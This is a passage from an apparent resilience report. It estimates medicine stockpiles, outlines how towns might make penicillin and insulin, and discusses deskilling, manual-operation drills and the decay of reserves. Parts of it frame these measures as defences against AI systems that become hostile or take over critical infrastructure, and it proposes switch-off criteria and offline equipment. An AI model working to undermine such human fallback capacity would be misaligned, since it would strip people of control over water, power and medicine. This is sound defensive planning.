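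For many tablets, the guess would probably be safe. *Expired Medication* cites tests of medicines 28 to 40 years past their dates, in which 12 of 14 active ingredients were at least 90% intact. American standards commonly allow a drug's strength to differ from its label by up to 10%, according to *Supplying a pharmacy for NASA exploration spaceflight*, so those 12 would usually pass on strength. But a patient having a severe allergic reaction could die if the adrenaline were too weak. A few drugs also break down into something harmful. Two lots of tetracycline, an antibiotic, failed because of a breakdown product that doctors have linked to kidney damage.

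### Insulin and dialysis

The programme's results cover neither insulin nor vaccines. Unopened insulin usually keeps for two or three years in a refrigerator, and freezing ruins it. In a town of twenty thousand, about 100 people have type 1 diabetes and would die without insulin, many within days or weeks. If each uses 40 units a day, they need 1.46 million units a year, or 1,460 standard vials. In their cartons, these would fill one household refrigerator. The clinic should split them between two refrigerators on separate power supplies and replace vials as patients use them. People with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin might need at least as much again, though many could live without it for a time.

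A short power cut would not spoil stored insulin. In 2021 Médecins Sans Frontières and the University of Geneva reported that insulin kept its strength for four weeks at temperatures that varied between 25 and 37°C.

Dialysis needs far more material. If 20 people in the town depended on it, the clinic would use 3,120 filters a year, or perhaps a few hundred if staff cleaned and reused them, as many clinics once did. Each session also uses about 120 litres of purified water, and staff have to remove the chlorine that the waterworks adds, because it destroys red blood cells if it enters a patient's blood. The machines run on software and need regular servicing.

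Peritoneal dialysis needs no machine. The patient runs sterile fluid into the abdomen through a tube, waits several hours while it absorbs waste from the blood, then drains it out. But at 8 litres a day each, 20 patients would use 58 tonnes of fluid a year. Patients also need surgery to fit the tube, so the clinic could not easily switch everyone to this method in the first week.

### The American stockpile in 2020

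The United States has kept a national store of emergency medicines since the late 1990s. The Strategic National Stockpile contains antibiotics, vaccines, antidotes and equipment to supplement state and local supplies. In 2020 it was far too small for COVID-19. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), by the health department's Office of Inspector General, reports that officials sent out about 12 million close-fitting N95 filter masks and 30 million other face masks, or about one mask for every eight Americans.

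The deliveries went well, and staff shipped 90% of the pandemic supplies in three rounds between 11 and 24 March, but then they had almost nothing left to send. The government had not fully replaced what it handed out in the 2009 flu pandemic. Hospitals and manufacturers kept little in reserve, states had no stockpiles, and much of the supply came from abroad. A 2019 exercise had predicted that other countries would keep masks for their own citizens. In a nationwide shutdown, the town would likewise compete with every other town for supplies from one central store.

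Old masks were more dependable than old ventilators. Government scientists tested nearly 4,000 respirator masks from the stockpile that were five to sixteen years old, and 98% still met the standards for filtering and ease of breathing, according to AIHA (2020), an association of workplace-health specialists. Ventilators need regular servicing, and The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reported that 2,109 were unavailable after a maintenance contract lapsed and a dispute delayed the next contractor. The health department later said that 16,660 had been ready for use and 2,425 in routine maintenance. The department ordered about 198,000 more in spring 2020 for nearly $2.9 billion, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*.

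The stockpile would still be of limited use to the town's clinic. GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, found that the government spent nearly $5 billion on the stockpile from 2015 to 2021, mostly for anthrax and smallpox. GAO also found that the stockpile often held less of a product than officials recommended. A 2026 copy of the HHS Office of Inspector General's web page still listed all six of its recommendations as open.

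The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which manages the stockpile, now concentrates on specialised products that are hard to buy commercially. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) assigns ordinary medical supplies to states, localities and tribes, but acknowledges they get no dedicated federal money for this. Some states, such as North Dakota, have built large stockpiles anyway. An American town's access to common antibiotics would therefore depend heavily on which state it was in.

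### A reserve of ingredients

The United States has a separate reserve of active ingredients, the substances that make medicines work. The White House's *Ensuring American Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Resilience*, an executive order of August 2025, described this reserve as "nearly empty" and ordered a six-month supply of ingredients for about 26 critical drugs. The reasons it gave for storing ingredients were that they generally cost less than finished drugs and keep longer. American factories make only about 10% of the active ingredients, by volume, in the medicines Americans use. Doshi (2026), in *America's Drug Supply Chain*, testified that China is the only source of a key starting material for nearly 700 active ingredients used in the United States.

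The first ingredients went into the reserve at the end of 2025. ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026) gives no quantities but reports "initial supplies" for painkillers, antibiotics, antidotes, asthma drugs, corticosteroids, and hormones for conditions such as diabetes and thyroid disorders.

Drug companies have promised more as part of pricing agreements with the government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) includes pledges of 98.8 kilograms of albuterol, 3.5 tons of the antibiotic ertapenem, and tablets containing 6.5 tons of the blood thinner apixaban. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Trump Administration Adds Nine Drugmakers to Most-Favored-Nation Program* (2026) lists a second round of pledges in August: 163 tons of levetiracetam for epilepsy, 71.4 tons of clindamycin, 45 tons of metronidazole, 6.75 tons of doxycycline, 4.8 tons of the blood-pressure drug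 amlodipine, and 25 kilograms of tacrolimus for transplant patients.

Weight is a poor measure of how many people these could treat. A week-long course of doxycycline is 1.4 grams, so 6.75 tons would make about 4.8 million courses, or one for every 70 Americans. An albuterol inhaler contains about 18 milligrams of the drug, so the much lighter pledge of albuterol would fill more than 5 million inhalers.

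It is also unclear how much has arrived. President Trump said on 31 August that officials were "topping it out", according to IANS's *US builds emergency medicine stockpile* (2026), but in September ASPR described "initial supplies". The contents may partly reflect what the companies in the agreements happen to make.

Somebody still has to turn the powder into medicine. *Strategic Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Reserve (SAPIR®)*, a page by Phlow, a company involved in the reserve, therefore treats factories as part of it. A pharmacist with a good scale could make capsules. The clinic in the earlier example uses 100 doses of antibiotic a day. If these were doxycycline, it would need 10 grams of powder a day, or 3.65 kilograms a year. The pharmacist would mix the powder evenly with a filler and press it into empty capsules on a hand-operated board, which can fill 100 at a time. Injections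 are much harder to make because they have to be sterile.

### Making penicillin

Penicillin V is a reasonable choice for local production because patients can swallow it. A mould makes it, in roughly these steps:

1. A microbiologist revives a pure, freeze-dried sample of a high-yielding mould and grows it in flasks, then in a small tank.
2. The crew moves it to a large sterile tank with sugar, a source of nitrogen such as corn extract, and phenoxyacetic acid, which the mould builds into the drug. They stir it, cool it and blow in sterile air for about a week.
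3. They filter out the mould, chill and acidify the liquid, and quickly move the penicillin into a solvent such as butyl acetate. It breaks down if it stays in the acid for long.
4. They draw it back into water, crystallise it as a potassium salt, then wash and dry the crystals.
5. A chemist checks the strength, impurities and leftover solvent before anyone makes tablets.

A crew making a hundred half-gram doses of penicillin a day needs 50 grams of the drug. If fermentation yields 1 gram per litre, about what factories achieved in the mid-1940s, and purification loses a third, the crew needs 75 litres of fermented liquid a day. A 1,000-litre tank could supply this with one good batch about every two weeks.

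Getting a good batch is the difficult part. Such a tank might take in 1,000 litres of air a minute, or about 10,000 cubic metres a week, and that much air could easily carry a million bacteria. Some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin, so a single leak past the filter can ruin the batch. Penicillin dust can also kill people with a severe allergy, so the plant needs its own building, away from other medicines. The first patient treated for an infection with purified penicillin was a policeman named Albert Alexander, at Oxford in 1941. He improved for several days, then died after the doctors ran out of the drug.

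A five-year supply of doxycycline for the same clinic would weigh 18 kilograms and need only a cool, dry room and occasional tests. The penicillin plant would need a microbiologist, a chemist, an engineer, solvents, filters and a batch every fortnight to keep the crew in practice. Storage is therefore better for any period shorter than the drug's shelf life.

### Making insulin

The 100 people with type 1 diabetes need about 51 grams of pure insulin a year. Most manufacturers make it with bacteria or yeast that carry a gene for human insulin or a precursor of it. With bacteria, workers grow the cells in a sterile tank, break them open and collect the protein, which usually forms inactive clumps. They dissolve the clumps and let the protein refold into the right shape. Enzymes cut away the surplus part, and several columns of fine resin separate the insulin from impurities.

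The workers then dissolve the insulin to an exact strength, add a preservative, pass it through a sterile filter and fill sterile vials. They have to test its strength and check for other proteins, live microbes and bacterial toxins that can cause fever or shock even when the bacteria are dead. The standard test for live microbes takes 14 days.

If the tank yields 1 gram per litre and a third of that reaches the vials, about 150 litres would supply the town for a year. The obstacles are therefore the enzymes, resins, filters, stoppers and tests rather than the size of the tank. Mistakes are also more dangerous than with penicillin, because a dose that is much too strong can kill within hours.

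Before the 1980s, companies extracted insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. At an old industrial yield of about 1 gram of insulin from 8 kilograms of pancreas, the town would need about 400 kilograms of pancreas a year, or about 5,000 pigs. During the Second World War, Eva Saxl, a diabetic refugee in Shanghai, and her husband Victor made insulin from water-buffalo pancreases in a borrowed laboratory and tested it on rabbits. By most accounts they kept more than 200 people alive. They had a city, a laboratory and a supply of buffalo, so their success is better evidence that a region could make insulin than that a small town could.

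A country of 10 million people would need about 25 kilograms of insulin a year for type 1 diabetes, which one small plant could make. The plant should be kept running, without outside network connections, because if it sat idle until an emergency, patients would receive the first batches its crew had ever made. ASPR (2026) says that keeping drug production going after a disaster requires trained staff, reliable inputs and quality systems, and an idle plant would lack the first two.

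### Drugs on demand

Smaller machines could reduce the need for large plants. In 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a refrigerator-sized machine that made four drugs: an antihistamine, a local anaesthetic, a sedative and an antidepressant. It pumped chemicals through heated tubes, then purified and dissolved the product. It could make hundreds to thousands of doses a day, and the products met American quality standards. In 2018 another MIT group used a benchtop system to make three protein drugs, including human growth hormone, in about three days each.

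These are good demonstrations, but neither group made an antibiotic or insulin. The first system also used purchased starting chemicals and solvents, and the second used purchased nutrients, filters and purification columns. A town would therefore have to store chemicals and spare parts instead of finished drugs, which makes sense mainly if nobody knows in advance which drug it will need.

The US Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response is funding four organisations to develop flexible drug production, including 3D printing of some medicines at or near hospitals. The projects use AI, automation and continuous quality monitoring. This is a serious drawback for a reserve against AI takeover unless the production equipment works offline and a chemist can check the medicines independently.

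### Who would be treated

The town should start with cheap treatments that help the most people. Staff can make a drink for dehydration from clean water, sugar and salt, and many people would need it if the water supply failed. Antibiotics, painkillers, dressings and the tablets people take every day come next.

| Need | People in the town | What a modest reserve could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea, minor wounds, common infections | Anyone | Five years or more, with tested drugs |
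| High blood pressure, epilepsy, thyroid disease | Several thousand | One to three years of tablets |
| Asthma and severe allergy | Over a thousand | About a year, with regular replacement |
| Type 1 diabetes | About 100 | About a year, if the refrigerators keep working |
| Kidney failure | About 20 | Weeks to a few months |
| Intensive care, radiotherapy, most new cancer drugs | Varies | Little or nothing |

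These durations are judgements about cost and storage, and a rich town could extend most of them. Even so, people who need dialysis would have to move early to a regional hospital with stored supplies, while the roads were open and fuel was available. After a year, people with type 1 diabetes would depend on the country having a working insulin plant. Very premature babies and people who needed a ventilator for weeks would probably die in the first days or weeks, even if the clinic was well stocked.

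## Who would know how to run the plants?

Every part of the reserve would need people who had done the work before. The insulin plant would need a crew that had made insulin, and the town would need about 25 people to run its six pumping stations by hand, plus others who could start a generator without outside power or turn a shaft on a manual lathe. Such people exist today mostly because employers need them for ordinary work. If AI systems take over that work, people may lose the skills to run the machines while the machines still work.

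### The Strategic Human Capacity Reserve

The ICML position paper that proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve attributes this danger to two trends that compound each other. One is deskilling, in which people lose proficiency in the tasks they delegate to AI. The other is supersession, in which AI develops abilities beyond current human expertise.

If a waterworks lets an AI system set the chlorine dose for five years, its operators may forget how to work it out, but they could relearn it from a colleague or a manual. If the system has also redesigned the treatment process in a way that no chemist understands, they have nobody to learn from. Practice prevents the first problem, deskilling. To guard against the second, supersession, the town would have to keep the older process in working order and practise running it, even if it was less efficient.

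AI has already taken over some of the work that helped plant staff maintain their skills. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control part of a chemical plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves that staff had previously set using their own judgement because conventional automation couldn't control them.

The position paper defines strategic resilience as a society's ability to "maintain power over critical systems relative to advanced AI". By this definition, resilience can fall even if operators keep all their skills. Operators who are as good as they were in 2020 have less power over a waterworks that has since become too complicated to run without AI.

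The paper lists three subjects for research: threat modelling, skill measurement and policy development. A threat model for the town would identify the jobs people must be able to do if AI systems are absent or hostile. Measurement would show whether people can still do those jobs, and policy would determine who has to practise and who pays. Some evidence on measurement already exists, mostly from hospitals and aviation.

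### Measured loss of skill

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to point out possible growths. They compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

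Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise, and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the tool.

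The study did not assign patients at random, so the later group may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also short enough for seasonal changes to matter, and the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Other researchers have found the opposite. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal about the same kind of tool. The Polish result is a good reason to test for deskilling elsewhere, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

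Research on pilots gives a better idea of which skills fade. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still fly by hand, though they were a little rusty. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small and had no earlier scores for the same pilots. But its main finding fits older research, which found that unused physical skills fade more slowly than those that depend on thought and accuracy (summarised in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan, 2026).

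Past experience does not make up for a lack of recent practice. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, also cited by Gan and Gan, recent flying was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was.

An operator at a waterworks will probably remember how to start a pump, but will find it harder to decide which pump to start when the screens are blank, or to notice that a gauge is wrong. A drill in which staff only turn switches would miss the skills they are most likely to have lost.

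### Fogbank and the Stinger missile

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and needed more Fogbank. By then almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the government had kept few records of the process. It had to build a new facility and work out the method again. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office put the extra cost at $69 million and the delay at a year or more.

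Better records might not have prevented this. The new facility's first material was not good enough, and engineers eventually found that a modern purification step was removing an impurity from one ingredient that the old process had depended on. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded the need for it.

Tacit knowledge usually means skill that people have but can't fully put into words, such as hearing that a lathe tool is about to slip. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and none managed it from published papers alone. Fogbank shows that a process can also work for reasons nobody knows. If the plant had kept running, a bad batch would have revealed the problem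 soon after the ingredient changed, while the old crew was still there to investigate.

The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, is a less extreme case because some of the people who had built it were still available. The US military had not ordered any for about 18 years when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That May, the US Army ordered 1,300 from Raytheon for $624.6 million, which also paid for work on obsolete parts. In June 2023 the company said it had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff how to build the missile, and had taken old test equipment out of storage. Deliveries from the order were not due until 2026.

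Lost skill explains only part of that wait, because suppliers had also stopped making some of the electronics and Raytheon had to redesign part of the missile. But the company wanted the retired workers even though it had the drawings, and ten years later it would have found far fewer of them.

American states were similarly lucky in 2020. Price describes how 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when some of the systems that paid unemployment benefits ran on COBOL, an old programming language that few people still learned. States had to call programmers out of retirement to keep the payments going.

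A reserve should still keep manuals, drawings and films of people at work, because they help a trained crew remember rare tasks and help a new crew learn faster. Fogbank's engineers eventually recovered the process, but they had years, a laboratory and money, and the town would have only half a day before its water tank ran out.

### How much practice is enough

Gan and Gan describe two industries that already have legal minimums for recent practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty, and every operator takes an annual operating test. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

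If the town applied the reactor rule to its 25 pump operators, they would need 175 eight-hour shifts a quarter in total. A single post, staffed around the clock, provides 273. The town could therefore keep enough people in practice for all six pumping stations by running one by hand all year and rotating the operators through it. The other five could stay automated until an emergency, with operators visiting occasionally to learn the layouts. A pump is much simpler than a reactor, so fewer shifts might be enough.

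Training people after the emergency begins is not a substitute, because they cannot help until they have learned the job. Gan and Gan show how large the initial reserve must be to cover that delay. In their example, which does not fix a unit of time, an organisation loses 10% of its capability in each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If a period were a month and the town lost operators to illness and exhaustion at that rate, it would need

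25 / 0.9^3 ≈ 34.3,

or 35 trained people at the start, to still have 25 in the fourth month. The loss rate is invented, but a town with exactly 25 operators would be short as soon as one fell ill.

Hours of practice are only a rough guide to ability. In 2013, aviation regulators encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, but three years later a government auditor found that the regulators could not tell how often pilots did so. The waterworks should log practice and also test people. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among sound cases and counting both the errors people miss and their false alarms. At the waterworks, a supervisor could alter some of the readings on a practice sheet. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could show that a crew had less than a third of the skill it needed, but could not reliably detect a small loss since the previous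 test.

### Drills, shifts, reservists and apprentices

The table compares four ways the town could maintain the crew: drilling all 25 operators for one day each quarter, running one station by hand, paying 15 former operators to train for ten days a year, or employing three apprentices.

| Remedy | Hours a year | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular drills | 800 | Tests the whole town's plan at once | Too little practice for difficult judgements |
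| A permanent manual station | About 8,700 | Keeps judgement and routine skills current | Covers only the faults that happen at that station |
| Paid reservists | 1,200 | Adds people quickly | They grow old, move away or take other jobs |
| Apprenticeships | About 6,200, plus teaching | Replaces people who retire | Takes years, and needs a plant that people run by hand |

The town should hold drills because they cost little and only a drill can show whether the waterworks, power station and clinic can all be run by hand on the same day. But four days of drills a year is only a seventh of the practice the reactor rule requires. Reservists are also good value, as long as the town has recently employed people to do the work. Once it stops employing operators, the pool of former operators it can recruit from stops growing.

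Apprenticeships solve that problem. If an operator's career lasts 25 years, the town has to replace about one of its 25 operators a year. With a three-year apprenticeship, it needs three apprentices at any time. They could work some of the shifts at the manual station, so the two remedies together would cost less than the table suggests. The best crew would probably be built around a permanent manual station with apprentices, with drills for everyone and reservists to cover illness and long emergencies.

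The town should start before its operators retire. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model and a simulation of 100 AI users to argue that, beyond a critical threshold, dependence on AI reinforces itself and becomes irreversible. The paper calls for randomised trials to measure the rates of change in its model. "Irreversible" may be too strong, since engineers relearned how to make Fogbank, but relearning a trade without teachers would take longer than most emergencies allow.

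### Proof before installation

One example of a resilience measure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is human-in-the-loop design, which keeps people involved so that critical functions continue when AI fails. A person in the control room doesn't achieve this if they have never run the plant without AI. Some people who work on AI safety therefore want operators to prove that they can, for example by doing it for 72 hours, instead of just saying so in a plan.

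The waterworks could be allowed to install an AI system only if its staff can run the plant without it. Staff would first agree on what should make them switch the system off, such as oscillating pumps or readings that contradict what they can see. A named person on each shift would have the authority to do it. With the system off, the crew would have to bring the plant to a stable state within a set time, perhaps 30 minutes, and run it safely for three days. After any real failure, the AI system would at first only make recommendations, which the people running the plant would compare with their own decisions.

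The best time for the first test is before installation, when the crew is still in practice and the town can cancel the purchase if the test fails. A system is harder to refuse once it runs the plant. Pendleton and colleagues similarly argue that critical infrastructure in general needs safeguards now, before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive.

A crew that passed the test once might not pass it five years later, so it would have to repeat the test, preferably with its newest members on duty. A three-day test is also too short to show whether a plant could meet the three-month target in CI Fortify. Twelve people working 12-hour shifts could staff all six pumping stations for three days, but they could not keep that up for three months.

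### Who would pay

The obvious objection is that nobody will pay for skills the market no longer demands. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) explains why firms tend to let such skills go. Cutting staff saves money immediately, and good output from an AI system makes it seem that the firm has replaced their ability too. The firm sees the loss only when something breaks. Rohde's argument is conceptual and draws mainly on software development, where it relies partly on the shortcomings of AI tools.

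Better tools would not solve the problem, and could make it worse. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors. With their weakest checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors in normal times, and its people still catch 75% when the checker first fails. With the strongest, it catches 99.3% in normal times but stops practising, and its people catch only 21.5% when the checker fails. The organisation finds practice not worthwhile even though it bears all the harm from its errors, so a water company that bore only part of the harm would have even less reason to pay for practice. The figures come from a model of checking, not from measurements of a waterworks, but a waterworks would face the same incentive.

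The objection is therefore right about voluntary spending, but governments can require practice, as they do for reactor operators and pilots. If every water company has to employ a trained crew, none will lose business to a competitor without one. In the model, if people must be able to catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails, costs rise by about 15% for the organisation with the strongest checker but don't rise for the other two. For the town, a permanent manual station would need 4.2 full-time workers. At $80,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $336,000 a year, or $17 per resident.

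Rarer skills would cost more per person and would need national funding, because a town can't reasonably pay for an insulin crew and a country may need only one or two. Governments already have a similar arrangement with military reservists, whom they pay to train for wars that may never happen.

Money may not attract enough recruits if they expect the trade to disappear. Price points out that people are reluctant to spend years learning a skill that doesn't seem to lead to a stable career, even when forecasts of the trade's decline are wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, advice that looked premature ten years later. An apprentice at the manual pumping station would probably want a long contract and a qualification useful elsewhere.

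## How do reserves decay, and what slows it?

Reserves decay because equipment ages, because the systems it must work with change until it is no longer compatible, and because people stop paying for the reserve once the threat seems to fade. Finland and Switzerland have slowed this for decades, mainly by having businesses sell and replace the stored goods through ordinary trade and by charging a levy to cover the cost. But their stocks are mostly grain, fuel and medicine, and a factory is much harder to keep this way.

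### Ageing, obsolescence and lost budgets

A machine ages even if nobody uses it. Rubber seals harden, grease dries out, batteries go flat and bare steel rusts in damp air. A heavy shaft that rests in one position for years can dent its bearings, so a careful storekeeper turns it by hand every few months. Engineers understand these problems well, and enough money and attention will solve most of them.

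Obsolescence is harder to notice because the stock may be in perfect condition. Switzerland stores enough diesel for four and a half months, but many newer diesel engines also need a urea solution, often sold as AdBlue, to clean their exhaust. Switzerland imports all of it. The Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023) forecast that consumption would rise as companies bought newer lorries and emergency generators. Two years later the office was still considering whether to require a stock. If the town replaced its old generators with new ones, it could have a full fuel store but lack the urea solution the engines need.

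Budgets are most at risk in quiet years, when few people notice a gap such as the unreplaced masks in the American medical stockpile.

### The chance that an idle plant starts

Suppose a small power station has 20 subsystems that must all work, such as the fuel pump, the governor and the cooling system. Each has a 2% chance per year of failing without anyone noticing. If the failures are independent, the chance that the whole station starts after t years without a test is

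0.98^(20 × t).

After ten years, the chance that everything still works is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If staff test and repair everything once a year, the chance is about 67% just before each test, when it is lowest, and averages about 82% over the year. To keep it at 90% or more, they have to do this about every three months.

| Upkeep | Chance of starting |
|---|---|
| No tests for ten years | 2% |
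| No tests for ten years, but two of every subsystem | 51% |
| Yearly test and repair, just before the test | 67% |
| Test and repair every three months, just before the test | 90% |
| Yearly test and repair, with two of every subsystem | 99% |

The formula assumes that subsystems fail independently, which is unrealistic because a leaking roof or a bad batch of seals would damage several at once. Shared causes make a single station more likely to start than the formula suggests. In the extreme case where all 20 subsystems always failed together, the untested station would have an 82% chance of starting after ten years. But shared causes also make duplicates less useful, because a country with fifty identical stations could lose most of them to the same fault.

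The calculation also optimistically assumes that old parts fail no faster than new ones, and that a test finds every fault and causes none.

A station that fails to start can still be repairable. After ten years, fewer than four of its 20 subsystems would have failed on average. A crew might fix them in a week with the right spare parts, but might never fix them without those parts.

### What upkeep costs

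GAO (1973) published the US Defense Department's estimates for storing about 8,200 machine tools, which had cost $41 million to buy. Five years in humidity-controlled buildings would cost $2.1 million, or about 1% of the purchase price per year. Five years in ordinary warehouses would cost $3.8 million, or nearly 2% per year. The humidity-controlled buildings cost more to occupy, but in ordinary warehouses staff would have to inspect the machines far more often and renew their protective coating several times. If the government left the machines untreated in a bad building, it could lose everything but their scrap value.

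Medical equipment is more expensive to keep. California bought three mobile hospitals for $18.3 million in 2006, and fresh supplies and a crew to set them up cost $1.7 million a year, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. That is about 9% of the purchase price.

If the town owned $4 million of machinery and $1 million of medical equipment, upkeep at these rates (2% and 9%) would cost $170,000 a year, or $8.50 per resident. This is about half the cost of the permanent manual pumping station. The estimate excludes the fuel and staff time needed to run the machines for tests.

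### The American machine-tool reserve

The machines in the 1973 estimate belonged to the National Industrial Equipment Reserve, which Congress set up in 1948 after the Second World War had shown that the armed forces might urgently need machine tools. According to GAO, the reserve held 11,400 tools at the end of 1972. They had cost $84 million, and most were lathes, grinders and milling machines from the 1940s and early 1950s. The Defense Department usually put newer equipment in a separate "general reserve" of about 23,000 pieces, which had cost $333 million.

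Both reserves were useful in the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1968 the department withdrew 1,190 machines from the national reserve and $627 million worth of equipment from the general reserve. When GAO's staff visited the main national depot in 1973, the machines they could see were in good condition.

The general reserve was in much worse shape a decade later. GAO's *DLA's Restructuring of the Industrial Plant Equipment General Reserve* (1984) counted 14,500 machines. They had cost about $385 million and were on average more than 25 years old, and most had not run for at least seven years. At the largest depot, in Mechanicsburg, Pennsylvania, 74% needed repairs before they could work at full capacity, although some of these could still do rougher work.

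Repairs were slow. GAO checked 53 machines that the depot had shipped in 1983 and found that 24 had taken between 9½ and 21½ months to repair and rebuild. Much of the delay came from waiting for parts, because some manufacturers had gone out of business and others would not make a part until they had enough orders for a batch. A 1981 Defense Logistics Agency review had concluded that repairing and delivering the equipment in a mobilisation would take at least three to five years.

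The machines had also become obsolete for much defence work. By 1973 the Defense Department owned $300 million worth of equipment controlled by punched tape, which GAO credited with tremendous gains in productivity. A presidential commission reported in 1983 that newer tools were faster and more accurate than those in the reserve.

But the same commission thought the old machines suited small job shops better than mass production. That was a drawback for the Pentagon, but the town's machine shop is a job shop, so machines that were obsolete for the Pentagon can still be useful there. A lathe from 1945 can still turn a pump shaft, and it has no software to tamper with.

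The armed services never told the reserve's managers which machines they would need in a war, so the managers based their decisions on how many had been in use in 1968, the busiest year of the Vietnam War. The Logistics Management Institute, a research organisation, called these decisions arbitrary and biased towards keeping machines. The centre that managed the reserve, among other work, cost $21.5 million in 1983, and could have kept more machines ready if it had had fewer to look after.

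The national reserve stopped making new loans to schools in late 1972 for lack of funds. In August 1984 the Defense Department approved a plan to dispose of general-reserve machines that had little recent demand and keep the rest ready for use. It is unclear when the last of the old stock left the reserve.

### Hospitals in boxes

The packaged disaster hospitals of the 1950s were meant for use after a nuclear attack. Each had 200 beds and 30 days of supplies. Periscope Film, a film archive and not an official source, reports that 1,800 were bought between 1953 and 1957 and 750 more after 1961, which would total about half a million beds.

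The government planned to store its packaged disaster hospitals permanently in unopened containers, near buildings that local officials could turn into hospitals. This made the supplies simple to store, but they couldn't be rotated, so the drugs would have passed their expiry dates within a few years. Rubber gloves and tubing don't last much longer in a warm warehouse. GAO's *Excessive procurement of equipment and supplies for packaged disaster hospitals* criticised the government for buying too much. Federal support ended in the early 1970s. There seems to be no reliable figure for the total cost.

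Fear of bird flu in 2006 led California to set up mobile hospitals. They were part of a programme that Symon (2020) puts at $200 million, with plans for 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and 21,000 extra beds. By 2011 the state had a large deficit and had not needed the hospitals in any major disaster. Legislators from both parties agreed to cut the maintenance money, which was about $2 in every $100,000 of the state's general fund.

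The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Save California’s ‘hospitals in a box’* (2011) warned that the hospitals would then be almost useless, because staff would have to recalibrate the instruments and replace old medicines before treating anyone. The state did not restore the programme. In March 2013 its emergency medical director told a Senate hearing that the state had no plan to maintain the hospitals in the next financial year, according to the Idyllwild Town Crier's *State stores emergency mobile hospitals* (2013). To save money, his agency had also removed the only one of the hospitals in Southern California, where a severe earthquake is one of the main risks. Most of the programme's other equipment went to local hospitals and agencies that had no money to maintain it, and much of it expired.

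During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials split up the three hospitals and sent the pieces around the state. ASPR TRACIE's *Augmenting Rural Hospital Capacity in California* reports that struggling hospitals received three to six tents each, which at times nearly doubled the space in their emergency departments. So the purchase was of some use, but tents need less maintenance than any other part of a hospital, and the state had to buy a lot of other equipment in a hurry.

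### How Switzerland pays for its stocks

Switzerland requires any company that imports more than a set amount of certain foods, fuels, fertilisers or medicines to sign a contract to store a fixed quantity at a fixed place. The Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Strategic stockpiling* explains that the company owns these goods and sells them through its normal business as it replaces them. A company that let its stock rot would therefore lose goods it could have sold.

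Each industry runs a guarantee fund, which charges a fee on imports or first sales and uses it to compensate the companies for storage and for falls in the value of their stock. Consumers ultimately pay for this through slightly higher prices. The state also guarantees bank loans for the goods, so the companies can borrow cheaply, and allows extra tax write-offs.

At the end of 2025, 261 companies held compulsory stocks worth 2.57 billion Swiss francs, according to a supervision report from the same federal office under its German name, the Bundesamt für wirtschaftliche Landesversorgung (*Berichterstattung über die Aufsichtstätigkeit und die Garantiefonds der Pflichtlagerorganisationen*, 2026). The system cost 137 million francs that year, or about 15 francs per resident. Inspectors made 832 checks and found 19 breaches, which the office can punish.

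The threat to Switzerland faded too. The yearly cost of its stockpiles fell from 43 francs per resident in 1995 to 12 in 2018, partly because interest rates fell and partly because the government greatly reduced the stocks of food and fuel. The organisations, contracts and warehouses remained, so the country could increase its stocks again without starting from nothing. Regular use probably helped the system survive. Between 2019 and 2022, officials released medicines 416 times to cover gaps in supply.

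Even so, some stocks were well below target at the end of 2025. Stocks of aviation fuel were 26% below. Stocks of one group of immunoglobulins, antibodies for patients with weak immune systems, were 85% below, because rotation depends on being able to buy replacements and supply had been so poor that the government suspended the requirement for a year.

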